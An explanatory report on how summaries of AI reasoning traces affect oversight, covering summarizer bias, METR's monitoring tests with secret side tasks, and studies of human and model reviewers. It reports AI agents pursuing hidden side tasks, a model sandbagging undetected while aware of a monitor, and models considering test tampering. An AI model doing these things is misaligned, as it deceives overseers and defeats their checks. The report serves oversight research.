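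The two methods rarely picked the same opinions. People who felt they were in the minority often said fairly ordinary things, but with words like "I'm not sure". The researchers think summarizers leave out these hesitant opinions because they lack confidence or clarity, and leave out unusual ones because models concentrate on dominant patterns. A worrying thought in a trace can easily be both unusual and hesitant, such as "Maybe I could just change the test? No, probably not."

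This is good evidence of a consistent bias, but the gaps are small and their meaning is uncertain. The scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.48. The random groups rule out group size as the explanation, but the scoring model might itself give unusual opinions lower scores. A summary meant to represent the public could also reasonably give less space to a view that fewer people hold.

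*Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity* (2023) found that a summary could match the overall opinion in a set of posts without covering the range of opinions. But most models captured the various positions well when the topic had no obvious minority opinion. The loss seems to depend on how lopsided the source is, and a long reasoning trace can be very lopsided.

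Instructions can help here too. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a method in which the model works out how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. This can help larger models cover minority opinions, but it works less consistently with smaller ones, which may fail at the counting step. A company that uses a small model to summarize traces quickly might therefore gain little from it.

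### Unpleasant content

Models can soften offensive language without being asked to. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase more than 23,000 sentences containing slang, slurs and similar expressions, with no other instructions. Ten linguists rated a sample without knowing which sentences were originals. After paraphrasing, only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo and 37.9% of the derogatory ones were still derogatory, while 87.1% of the formal sentences stayed formal.

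Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to training that discourages harmful language. The model was not dropping offensive words to save space, since a paraphrase has no length limit. It refused outright only 232 times in about 70,000 attempts, so a refusal would rarely have alerted a reader. Several small models that classified the same sentences also tended to rate the paraphrase as no milder than the original, so an automated check might miss the change.

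Rewriting text can remove the evidence another system needs. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) used models to clean up and explain text before a classifier checked it for hate speech. In toxic comments and hateful memes, the models censored or reworded the phrases that marked the text as hateful. The researchers had to tell the models to preserve offensive expressions and list them separately. A summarizer for safety reviewers could have a similar instruction to quote suspicious phrases word for word.

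News summaries also lose emotion. Xia and colleagues found that the browsers toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and introduced anger into only 2.3% of those that didn't. They reduced negativity in 34.8% of negative articles and introduced it in 8.8% of neutral ones. For fear, the two figures were closer, at 21.2% and 11.7%. Edge reduced anger in 73% of angry articles and Comet in 42%. A calmer summary may still report every fact, but Xia and colleagues point out that a writer's tone can convey how urgent or important something is.

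Other results do not fit a simple tendency to make things pleasant:

- Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied 27 models and looked for framing, the selective emphasis that shapes how readers interpret an event. The models' news summaries often contained more of it than summaries written by people.
- *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing in about 15% of summaries. In news interviews, the shifts from neutral to negative were almost as common as the reverse, and in product reviews the models played down praise.
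- *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined edits to essays rather than summaries. In one example, a model removed the drawbacks of self-driving cars. Across the essays, however, the models increased negative language as well as positive.

The clearest null result concerns political censorship. DeepSeek's R1 avoids many subjects that are sensitive in China when users ask about them directly. *R1dacted* (2025) had the model summarize and translate 1,965 Chinese-language articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no evidence of censorship. A model can evidently summarize a text about a subject it is unwilling to discuss when asked directly.

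There is strong evidence that models soften offensive wording, but only weak evidence that they remove unpleasant facts. This difference matters less to a safety reviewer than it seems, because softer wording can also hide a problem. Baker and colleagues quoted a model that planned to "fudge" a task. If a summary said the model had planned to "simplify" the task, a reviewer would still learn about the plan but would not see why it needed investigating.

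### From documents to reasoning traces

The rates in these studies should not be applied to reasoning summaries. A clinical note had about a quarter as many sentences as its consultation. A 400-token summary of 20,000 tokens of reasoning is one-fiftieth the length of the original, so it has to omit far more. Hallucination rates also rose with article length in Vectara's tests. The longest articles there were only somewhat longer than 20,000 tokens, and many agent transcripts are much longer.

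Summarizers probably favor repeated themes in AI reasoning too, and the tendency may be stronger there because a model that is stuck on a problem keeps returning to its main approach.

Abandoned ideas are a larger difference between articles and traces. Writers usually delete false starts from their articles, so a summarizer of articles seldom has to decide what to do with them, but a trace keeps them all. The easiest way to summarize a trace clearly is to include only the steps that led to the answer. A summarizer that includes a rejected idea could get the rejection wrong, as GPT-4 did when it reversed statements in consultations. A reviewer might then blame a model for something it had decided against, or clear a model that had gone ahead.

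Unlike traces, documents are also organized to show readers what matters, which helps a summarizer. A scientist puts the main finding in the abstract, and a reporter puts the news near the top. A model writing a trace has no reader to guide, so it may not set a plan to cheat apart from the arithmetic around it.

The results on unpleasant content are the least certain to transfer to summaries of AI reasoning. "I could edit the test file" contains no slur and expresses no anger, so training a model to avoid offensive language would not obviously make it soften the sentence. Training a model to care about safety might even make it more likely to report the sentence. A summarizer may still leave out hazardous detail, because the company may not want customers to see it.

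The clinical experiments are the most encouraging comparison, because a company could also tell its summarizer which details to keep. But doctors had already agreed that a drug allergy belongs in a note, and the word "allergy" is easy to recognize, whereas signs of deception have no standard wording.

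## What direct comparisons of reasoning and summary show

Direct comparisons are scarce and small because checking a summary of a commercial model's reasoning requires the raw trace, which the companies that sell the leading models withhold. The most detailed comparison covers 33 traces of models solving mathematics problems. The evidence on anything closer to misbehavior is indirect.

### Thirty-three traces from a mathematics competition

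In August 2026, outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning traces from several commercial models and compared some of them with the summaries the companies had returned. They used problems from AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, and kept only recovered traces whose length was within 5% of the length the company reported. This left 18 traces from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers used models to look for possible discrepancies, then inspected every trace and summary by hand.

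The comparison used mathematics problems, and an AIME problem gives a model no test file to edit and no one to deceive. The comparison therefore can't show whether summaries keep suspicious sentences, but it can show whether they keep hedges, checks and false starts, which also matter to a safety reviewer.

One problem asked for the area of a region in the form a√b, and then for the sum of a and b. Opus 4.8 began by trying to remember the solution: "known answer a+b=510 where area=225√3/2? Let me recall." It then abandoned the remembered area and calculated the correct one, 507√3, which does give 510. The summary kept the calculation, but it also stated the abandoned area as a definite value, two sentences before giving the calculated one. An attentive reader might notice that one region had two areas, but couldn't tell that the first was a guess.

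In another pair, the trace and the summary both opened with the answer, 293, and then went through the same calculation. The trace introduced the calculation with "Let me verify by computing", and the summary with "Let me set up coordinates". The summary lost the only cue that the model was checking an answer it already had, so its reader could think the calculation had produced the answer. This matters if the reader wants to know whether a model solved a test question or remembered it. However, the finding depends on a single phrase in a recovered text, and a matching length doesn't prove that every word is right.

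The third failure was much larger. GPT-5.6 Sol had to calculate a probability about letters grouped into pairs. In its trace, it counted 1,920 favorable pairings out of 10,395, simplified the fraction to 128/693 and ended with remarks about how to present the solution. The summary covered only those remarks and included none of the mathematics. It also described a step-by-step approach as "a great way to clarify things", although in the published part of the trace the model noted only that the user had asked for one. If the model had considered cheating halfway through, a reader could not have learned this from the summary.

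Encouragingly, the summaries in the same comparison usually kept a potentially embarrassing detail. In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it, which suggests that it may have remembered the problem. In 8 of those 9 cases, the summary also stated the answer first.

But nine cases are too few to establish a rate, since eight out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about half to nearly 100%. The early answer was also unusually easy to keep, because it tended to come at the start of the trace, where summarizers do best, and because the answer is the main subject of a mathematics trace. A passing thought about editing a test file has neither advantage. The three failures don't give an error rate either, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

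### How much text disappears

The researchers who recovered the traces also found that Claude models' hidden reasoning on competitive programming problems was about five times as long as the summary.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much summaries compress the reasoning of a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini. They couldn't see the traces, so they worked out the length of each one from the number of tokens OpenAI reports billing for. Among summaries that weren't empty, the median length was about 592 tokens and the median compression was about 4.2-fold.

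Both figures show far less compression than a summary one-fiftieth the length of its trace. But they come from single problems, and the GPT-5.4 mini traces were probably only a few thousand tokens long, so they are weak evidence of how much is compressed when an agent works for hours. Compression also varies by product and over time. When Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025, it said that only about 5% of thought processes needed summarizing and most of the others were short enough to show in full, so many early "summaries" were the raw trace.

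A summary one-fifth as long as its trace could cover more than 20% of the trace's atomic statements, because traces are wordy and repetitive, or it could cover far less. Zhang and colleagues print a GPT-5.4 mini summary for a problem about vectors. It contains a list of planned steps and a stated aim to make each one clear, but no intermediate results or answer.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives a rough idea of how much a summary reveals about its trace. They wanted to show that hiding traces doesn't stop competitors from copying a model's abilities. They trained a model to write a plausible trace from a question and its answer, with or without a summary, and tested it on DeepSeek's R1, whose real traces are public. They scored the word overlap between the invented and real traces from 0 to 100. In the realistic version, the score was 52.8 with the summary and 49.0 without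 it.

So the summary added less than four points to what the question and answer already revealed. Zhang and colleagues think word overlap understates the summary's value, and they used their own small summarizer, which imitated the style of GPT-5.4 mini's summaries. Still, the result makes sense for mathematics, where the question and answer largely determine the ordinary steps. But nobody could infer from a question and its answer that a model had thought about editing a test file, so a reviewer can learn that only if the summary includes it. A reconstructed trace wouldn't help, because it would read like real reasoning whether or not the model had thought any of it.

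Sometimes there is no summary. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 three kinds of instructions for predicting how the European Court of Human Rights would rule on complaints about freedom of expression.

| Instructions | Empty summaries | Average hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task description | 50% | 1,709 tokens |
| Method written by a legal expert | 20% | 2,016 tokens |
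| Method drawn from the court's own guide | 7% | 3,550 tokens |

Summaries were missing most often where the model reasoned least, so OpenAI's system may skip some short traces. But 1,709 tokens is more than two pages of text, and skipping short traces would not easily explain AISI's finding that up to 80% of GPT-6 Astra's summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The legal study's dataset also had only 30 cases, and the model reasoned more in the third setting partly because the researchers had set it to a higher effort level. The percentages therefore don't show why summaries were missing.

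Raina and colleagues graded only the legal assessment in the model's answer, not the summaries that did arrive. They described a summary as at most a compressed and possibly unfaithful digest, which left "nothing reliable to score". A reviewer who receives an empty summary at least knows that something is missing, but the GPT-5.6 Sol summary that covered only closing remarks looked complete.

### Monitors that read summaries

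Summaries weaken oversight if a monitor catches less when it reads them instead of the raw traces. A clean test would give the same monitor the same runs twice, once with summaries and once with raw traces. No published experiment does this for a commercial summarizer. METR came closest, in the project where it had raw traces from GPT-5 but only summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR gave each agent a main task and a secret side task, such as copying a line of text into a file or installing a software package with a known security hole. METR told each monitor only about the main task. The monitor read a transcript of the run and estimated the probability that the agent had been doing something else. METR set the alarm threshold so that a monitor would flag 5% of the runs in which the agent did only its main task. It then measured how many successful side tasks the monitors caught on average.

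| Agent | Reasoning shown to the monitor | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | Raw trace | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 72% | 78% |

Raw traces raised the catch rate by 28 percentage points and summaries by only 6. Monitors already caught most of Claude's side tasks, which left less room for improvement and could explain part of the difference, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. Raw traces cut the monitors' misses by more than half, from 48% of runs to 20%, while summaries cut them by about a fifth, from 28% to 22%.

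METR warns that the two agents' results aren't directly comparable, because they come from different sets of runs. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI's models to monitor the GPT-5 runs with raw reasoning. It used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and set each alarm threshold from a handful of innocent runs. METR has corrected the figures twice since it published them in January 2026. Before the July correction, the gain for GPT-5 was 58 points.

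A more serious difficulty is that Claude's reasoning may reveal less than GPT-5's, even in full. *Monitoring Monitorability* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still returned its raw traces. It was the hardest model in that comparison to monitor through its reasoning, while monitors that saw only its answers did relatively well. METR's Claude results have the same pattern, but the earlier study used no summarizer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an older model, and the OpenAI researchers who ran that study used only OpenAI models as monitors, which might have favored OpenAI's traces. Even so, METR's experiment is weak evidence that summaries caused the difference.

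METR's transcripts suggest that summaries could hurt monitoring most when an agent does most of a side task in its reasoning and then writes a short result to a file. GPT-5 tended to miss such runs when it was the monitor. One side task was to count the odd numbers in a list of seven. A monitor that can read the counting in the raw trace can connect the digit in the file to the side task. If it sees only a summary such as "recorded some notes", it can't make that connection, even if it also sees the agent's actions.

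Summaries could also have helped with length. The raw reasoning made some transcripts too long for the older monitors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't process 23% of its runs. METR planned to split long transcripts into chunks instead, which would solve the same problem without losing text.

Other researchers have avoided summaries. When OpenAI's researchers compared their models with other companies' models in *Monitoring Monitorability*, they left out the Claude 4 models and the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series because customers can see only summaries of those models' reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) includes two Gemini 2.5 models because its researchers had access to the models' internal traces, which they used instead of the summaries that users see. They limited the study to models whose traces they could read.

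Both decisions are reasonable, since a low score based on summaries could reflect the summarizer rather than the model. But they leave many of the most widely used models out of comparisons between companies. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that outsiders can't reproduce a developer's monitorability scores without the traces. They propose five disclosures for companies, including access to raw traces for qualified outsiders and the rate at which harmful behavior escapes the monitor. None of the five measures whether summaries preserve what the traces contain.

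### When a model writes for a reader

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so researchers can freely study both their reasoning and what they write afterward. These studies usually compare the reasoning with the model's answer, not with a summary, but they show what a model leaves out when it writes for a reader.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, the model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the answer did not mention it. This share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In another 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint.

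Young counted keywords, so some traces may have mentioned a hint without admitting that it mattered. An answer also has a different purpose from a summary, and a summarizer asked to describe the reasoning might well report the hint. Still, the results show that a trace can mention a hint that the answer leaves out. The wide range of results suggests that this loss isn't inevitable.

*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, compares the reasoning that six models, some open and some proprietary, write before their answers with the reasoning they write in their answers when researchers ask for it. The two kinds of text differ consistently in a few ways, including how much the model talks to itself, checks its work and backtracks. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell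 the texts apart more than 90% of the time. The differences were larger on harder problems and when the reasoning changed the final answer.

The researchers then had models underperform on purpose while knowing that a monitor was reading. Claude Sonnet 4 did this undetected 47% of the time when it reasoned in its answer and 8% when it reasoned beforehand, mainly because the model left out explicit statements of its intent. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors reading an agent's reasoning were significantly more effective when the agent didn't know about them.

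These results don't transfer directly to summaries. A model writes its own visible reasoning and can shape it to hide something, but there is no obvious reason a separate summarizer would hide things on that model's behalf. Sonnet 4 also complicates the comparison because Anthropic summarizes longer thinking from its model family. Some of its "hidden" reasoning may have been a summary, and if so, the summary still gave the monitor plenty of useful information.

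The list of differences is more relevant because it shows that checking and backtracking set hidden reasoning apart, and the Opus 4.8 summaries blurred these same features. One summary dropped "Let me verify" and another dropped the question mark after a guess. A summarizer that turns a trace into clean exposition may remove such features even if it isn't designed to conceal anything. Backtracking matters most to a safety reviewer, since a model that considers a deception and rejects it is backtracking.

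### Why these summarizers lose content

One problem with commercial summarizers, which a summarizer of news articles doesn't have, is that companies train them to leave things out. OpenAI trained the summarizer for its o1 model not to produce disallowed content, and tested the result. In the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the summarizer for those models scored 0.95 on a metric called not_unsafe, which measures how often a text stays within OpenAI's content policy. The *Deep research system card* describes similar tests of the summarizer for deep research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports from online sources.

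These tests make sense for text that customers will read, but a blank summary would pass them. OpenAI pairs not_unsafe with a second metric when it evaluates its models' answers, to check that the model still complies with harmless requests. Summarizers also need a second metric, to check whether the summary mentions, in safe terms, that the trace contained something hazardous.

It is unclear how much this training affects other suspicious content. The training is most likely to affect dangerous chemistry or working attack code, and less likely to affect plans to cheat or doubts about whether a situation is a test, because neither breaks a content policy.

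The summarizer is also often weaker than the model it summarizes. Anthropic said it used a smaller model to condense Claude 4's thinking, and OpenAI used o3-mini, one of its small models, to summarize the reasoning in deep research. The researchers who compared the AIME traces with their summaries thought the failures were consistent with a less capable model summarizing a more capable one.

METR's monitors provide better evidence of what weaker models miss. Each monitor wrote a short review of an agent's run, in effect a summary by a reader looking for problems. In one run, an agent stopped halfway through a machine learning task to solve an unrelated puzzle about probabilities. GPT-4o wrote that the agent had kept to its plan, and put the probability that it had done anything else at zero. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same probability for an agent that had downloaded and run a tool for finding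 security holes.

In another case GPT-4o did identify that tool but classed it as possibly part of the main task. A summarizer that made the same judgment might leave the tool out or describe it as routine diagnostics. More capable monitors did better on the whole, so a company could probably improve its summaries by using a stronger summarizer. But when GPT-5 reviewed a run in which the agent kept checking that a strange phrase was in its notes file, it called the note-taking benign and didn't mention the phrase. METR thought a person would probably have found the behavior suspicious.

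When a summary appears while the model is still reasoning, the summarizer has to write the early parts before the rest of the trace exists. Saving a copy of a test file, for example, looks routine, so a summarizer could reasonably skip it. The step becomes important if the model edits the original file 10,000 words later, but by then the reader already has that part of the summary.

Summarizing in pieces might also explain the GPT-5.6 Sol summary that covered only closing remarks. It had one heading, "Formulating steps", and one paragraph. Zhang and colleagues found headed sections in about 93% of GPT-5.4 mini's summaries, so this one looks like the last section of a longer summary whose earlier sections never appeared. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its summarizer divides a trace or how much earlier text it receives.

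The trace may also be hard to read. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its trace for this problem in fragments such as "gcd? 128 and 693 none." Near the end, it noted that putting the two-letter words in alphabetical order "means compare first; unique first", which seems to mean that no two words begin with the same letter, so their first letters settle the order. The summary turned this into a plan to list the words alphabetically, "focusing on unique words first", which is fluent but makes no sense as mathematics. Opus 4.8 wrote in more ordinary sentences, and its summaries followed the calculations closely. But the two companies use different summarizers, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the traces.

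### No measurement of selective omission yet

No published study has measured whether summaries of AI reasoning omit suspicious steps more often than ordinary steps of similar length and position. The AIME comparison had both the reasoning and the summaries, but the reasoning contained no suspicious steps. METR's experiment did include suspicious steps, but it had either the reasoning or the summaries for each agent, not both. Young had thousands of reasoning traces that mention a misleading hint, but compared them with answers rather than summaries.

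The AIME sample would have been too small in any case. Even if each of the 33 traces had contained one suspicious sentence, summarizers that kept a fifth of all sentences regardless of content would have kept three or fewer of the suspicious ones about 8% of the time.

OpenAI's researchers already have most of what a larger experiment would need. The tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* give a monitor the trace alone, the actions and answer alone, or everything. The researchers designed the tests to work with any other kind of evidence, so a summary could be a fourth option. Some of the tests are coding tasks that a model can pass only by tampering, so the researchers don't need the model's reasoning to know when it has cheated.

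The monitor's score is the share of true cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. In a hypothetical example, if a monitor caught 90% of the cheating from raw traces and 60% from summaries, and cleared 95% of the innocent runs both times, its score would fall from about 0.86 to 0.57. A real drop of that size would show that the monitor performs much worse with summaries. To tell whether the loss was selective, the researchers would also have to count how many matched ordinary statements the summaries kept.

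Outside researchers could run a similar experiment on open-weight models with their own summarizer, perhaps starting with traces like Young's. The results would apply to that summarizer, but not necessarily to those Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use.

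## How well people judge summaries and detect problems from them

A summary that keeps a suspicious step helps only if the reviewer notices the step. Studies with human readers rarely test this. In most of them, annotators (people hired to label text) grade a summary by comparing it with its source. A task-based evaluation does test it. Reviewers use the summary to do their real job, such as deciding whether a model cheated, and researchers count the real problems they flag (hits) and the harmless runs they flag (false alarms).

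Task-based evaluation is closer to what a safety reviewer needs to know, but it is very rare. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words and found only one that used it. In 73% of the papers, nobody evaluated the long summaries by hand. The survey stops in September 2022, so practice may have improved.

### Grading a summary against its source

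The simplest way to grade a summary is to rate it on a scale. An annotator reads a news article and its summary, then rates from 1 to 5 how well the summary covers the important information. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators agreed poorly on such ratings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

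The ratings may not have depended much on the articles either. When annotators from the same pool rated the summaries without seeing the articles, the average scores of the 12 summarizers hardly changed (the correlation was 0.93). Longer summaries tended to get higher scores. In a smaller comparison of four systems, annotators rated OpenAI's GPT-3 highest for coverage, although its summaries contained the fewest facts from human-written summaries. They also disliked the human-written summaries, so those may have been a poor standard. Still, asking reviewers whether a reasoning summary seems complete would probably measure how well it reads.

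Annotators agree better when they judge smaller pieces of text. In span marking, they highlight the exact words in a summary that the source doesn't support. Similarly, Krishna and colleagues had three annotators decide whether the source supported each clause of a summary, and calculated each annotator's score as the share of clauses they marked as supported. On a 100-point scale, the annotators' scores for a summary had an average standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 14.0 when annotators rated the whole summary at once.

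Annotators could save time by checking only half the clauses in each summary and still rank the summaries in nearly the same order. That works for comparing summarizers, but if one clause misstates a model's motive, an annotator who checks a random half has a 50% chance of missing it. Annotators also can't find what a summary left out by checking the clauses it contains.

Protocols based on atomic statements can count omissions. Liu and colleagues used one to build RoSE, a benchmark with about 22,000 human evaluations of summaries. Annotators checked each summary for statements drawn from a human-written reference summary, as in the Pyramid method, but counted every statement equally.

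Agreement rose to about 0.75 because each decision was a yes or no. Writing the lists took 2 to 5 minutes per reference summary and about 150 hours in total. Checking a summary against its list cost between $0.15 and $0.55.

These times are low because the texts were short. The reference summaries in the largest dataset averaged 55 words. At two minutes for every 55 words, listing the statements in a 15,000-word trace would take about nine hours, far longer than reading it.

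Even when agreement is high, the lists can only be as complete as the reference summaries behind them, as with FineSurE's key facts. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written as model answers for two collections of medical consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and the average was 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies in the first collection. The standard was strict, since a good clinical note can leave out some of what was said. Still, this many discrepancies in clinicians' model answers suggest that a human-written summary of a reasoning trace may not be a reliable standard for what a reviewer needs.

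### Why missing text is hard to notice

An annotator can check a sentence in a summary by looking for the passage that supports it, but to find an omission, they have to remember the whole source and decide what the summary should have kept. Few people could do that with a 15,000-word trace.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people notice missing steps in a model's reasoning. The researchers showed 800 online workers one example each, with a picture, a short scenario, and a model's reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable. They had removed an important step from the reasoning in some examples and added a contradiction or an invented detail in others. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Six AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did a similar task.

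| Planted error | Flagged by people | Flagged by models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also flagged 15.5% of the examples with no planted error, so removing a step raised the rate by only 24 percentage points. The other two kinds of error raised it by more than 50 points. Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. They were also members of the public judging moral questions, not safety reviewers. But they had to judge the shortened reasoning without seeing the original, as an outside researcher with a commercial summary does.

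Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning was hedged and 40.5% of the time when it was confident, while their trust in the model barely changed. Losing hedges in a summary is therefore more worrying, because the more confident text may also make readers less likely to look for problems.

Some evidence suggests that experts don't find omissions harder to catch than errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained mistakes planted by researchers. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and a share of the other errors in the same range. Physicians know what a message to a patient should contain, which may help them notice what is missing. A safety reviewer doesn't know what a particular trace should contain. For example, if a model considered editing the test file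 while repairing a program, a summary that left this out would still look complete. This explanation would reconcile the two results, but no study has tested it.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why reviewers miss omissions. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry in a list, but has to redo the work of writing the list to find a missing one. The researchers planted both kinds of mistake in lists of acceptable answers and had language models review them. With false alarms subtracted, the models detected 30% of the wrong additions and 9% of the omissions, and the second figure was not clearly above zero. The experiment used only one way of running the review, so better instructions might help.

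### Models that replace annotators

Researchers often use models to grade summaries because annotators are slow and expensive. But in 2025, models had serious trouble detecting missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The score was F1, which is high only when a model finds most of the missing items and lists few others.

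F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, had the best average score, 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. When the researchers inserted lines into poems instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5%.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would struggle to find a single omitted sentence. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate parts of a text to one another, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Putting a visible placeholder at each gap improved scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. Marking omissions in a summary might help an automated grader in the same way, though the markers would have to be very selective if the summary dropped nearly everything.

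These scores are out of date, but no newer ones seem to be available. The project's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists 14 models, as the paper did, with the same four at the top. Current models would probably do much better, and an agent that can run code could compare the two copies line by line. That comparison wouldn't work on a summary, which rewords its source and is supposed to leave most of it out.

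Newer results from Park and colleagues suggest that missing steps were still hard to detect in 2026, though the difficulty depends heavily on the instructions. With a general question about errors, 31% of missing steps were detected, compared with 79% when the prompt described the types of error to look for. The false alarm rate was 20% in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90% but also flagged half of the sound examples.

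Asking the grader the same question repeatedly was less useful. In a separate test with five attempts per example, the grader identified contradictions every time but identified missing steps in 28.4% of attempts. For more than half of the examples with a missing step, it failed to find the problem in all five attempts. A company that uses a model to check its summaries for omissions would therefore do better to improve the instructions than to repeat the check more times.

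### Predicting unsafe answers from reasoning

A reviewer who reads the raw trace can still reach the wrong conclusion. In a July 2025 study, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach gave seven computer science graduate students harmful requests and the reasoning that small open-weight models had written about them. For each of 60 cases, the students predicted whether the model would then give a safe answer, such as a refusal, or an unsafe one.

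Students who had first received 100 labeled examples scored an F1 of 0.52 at identifying the safe answers, and those who hadn't scored 0.57. The two groups were right 76% and 78% of the time, but up to 75% of the answers in the researchers' datasets were unsafe, so someone who always predicted "unsafe" might have done almost as well. The students also disagreed with each other a good deal. Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance agreement, was 0.29 for the group with examples and 0.50 for the group without. The study is too small to show that the examples did harm, but they evidently didn't help much.

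A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its text, did better than both groups when trained on the same 100 examples. Chan and colleagues also compared the probe with automated readers on a larger set of cases. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for one model's responses to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests.

| Method | What it uses | F1 |
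|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Internal activity | 69.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Reasoning text | 52.1 |
| Ready-made harmful-content classifier | Reasoning text | 51.8 |
| Text classifier trained for the task | Reasoning text | 43.6 |
| Guessing at the base rate | Nothing | 27.0 |

The probe had the best F1 on every model and benchmark in the comparison. But on two models derived from DeepSeek's R1, a text classifier matched or beat it on a second measure, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold.

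The readers failed mainly because the reasoning was a poor guide to the answer. In one case, the model acknowledged that the request was illegal and it shouldn't help, then gave the instructions anyway. This is a failure of trace faithfulness, and an accurate summary would have had the same flaw. In interviews, some students said they had relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning or the word "illegal", which did not predict the answer. One estimated that studying the 100 examples would take at least 12 hours.

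Predicting what a model will do next is harder than spotting a sentence in which it plans to cheat, so these scores probably understate how well people can review raw traces. The models were also small, and their training in mathematics had weakened their safety behavior. Still, the study is evidence that reviewers can miss problems even with the full text. A probe could help a company's own safety staff, but outside researchers can't use one on a commercial model without access to its internal activity.

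### When a summary beats the raw trace

No published study appears to have given human reviewers both the raw traces and the summaries of the same runs and compared what they caught. The results that come closest involve automated monitors, such as METR's comparison of GPT-5 and Claude and the finding that excerpts can help a monitor detect sabotage. But it is possible to state what such a study would have to show. For a single run, a summary improves the chance of detection when

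chance the summary keeps the evidence × chance the reviewer notices it there > chance the reviewer notices it in the raw trace

Suppose a reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a suspicious sentence in a long trace and a 70% chance of noticing it in a short summary. If the summary keeps such sentences 60% of the time, the chance of detection is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, slightly better than reading the trace. If it keeps them only 50% of the time, the chance falls to 0.35, which is worse than reading the trace. The summary breaks even when it keeps about 57% of them. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for commercial summaries.

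Defenders of summaries and defenders of raw traces can both be right, because they tend to have different jobs in mind. A reviewer who has time to read only a tenth of a trace, and would notice 90% of the suspicious sentences in that part, has a 9% chance of catching a given suspicious sentence. If readers notice 70% of the suspicious sentences in a summary, the summary could match that by keeping just 13% of those in the trace. An investigator who studies one incident for days might have a 90% chance of finding the sentence in the raw trace. With the same 70% rate, even a summary that kept everything would give its readers only a 70% chance.

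The first number in the condition is the hardest to estimate, and overall coverage is a poor guide to it. At 20% coverage, if the summarizer chose statements regardless of their content, the reviewer would have a 14% chance of detecting the problem. If it selectively left out suspicious statements and kept only 5% of them, the chance would be 3.5%. Good instructions, however, might raise the chance well above the break-even point.

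The second number depends on the summarizer too, since softer wording, such as "simplify" for "fudge", makes the evidence harder to notice.

The condition understates the value of summaries when the goal is to find as many problems as possible across many runs. Suppose a reviewer can read one long trace or 20 short summaries in an hour. In 100 hours, they could read 100 traces or 2,000 summaries. If 1% of runs contain misbehavior, about one of those traces or 20 of those summaries would come from bad runs. At the rates above, the reviewer would expect to catch 0.4 cases from the traces and 7 from the summaries, even though these summaries keep only half of the suspicious sentences and make the reviewer less likely to catch misbehavior in any single run.

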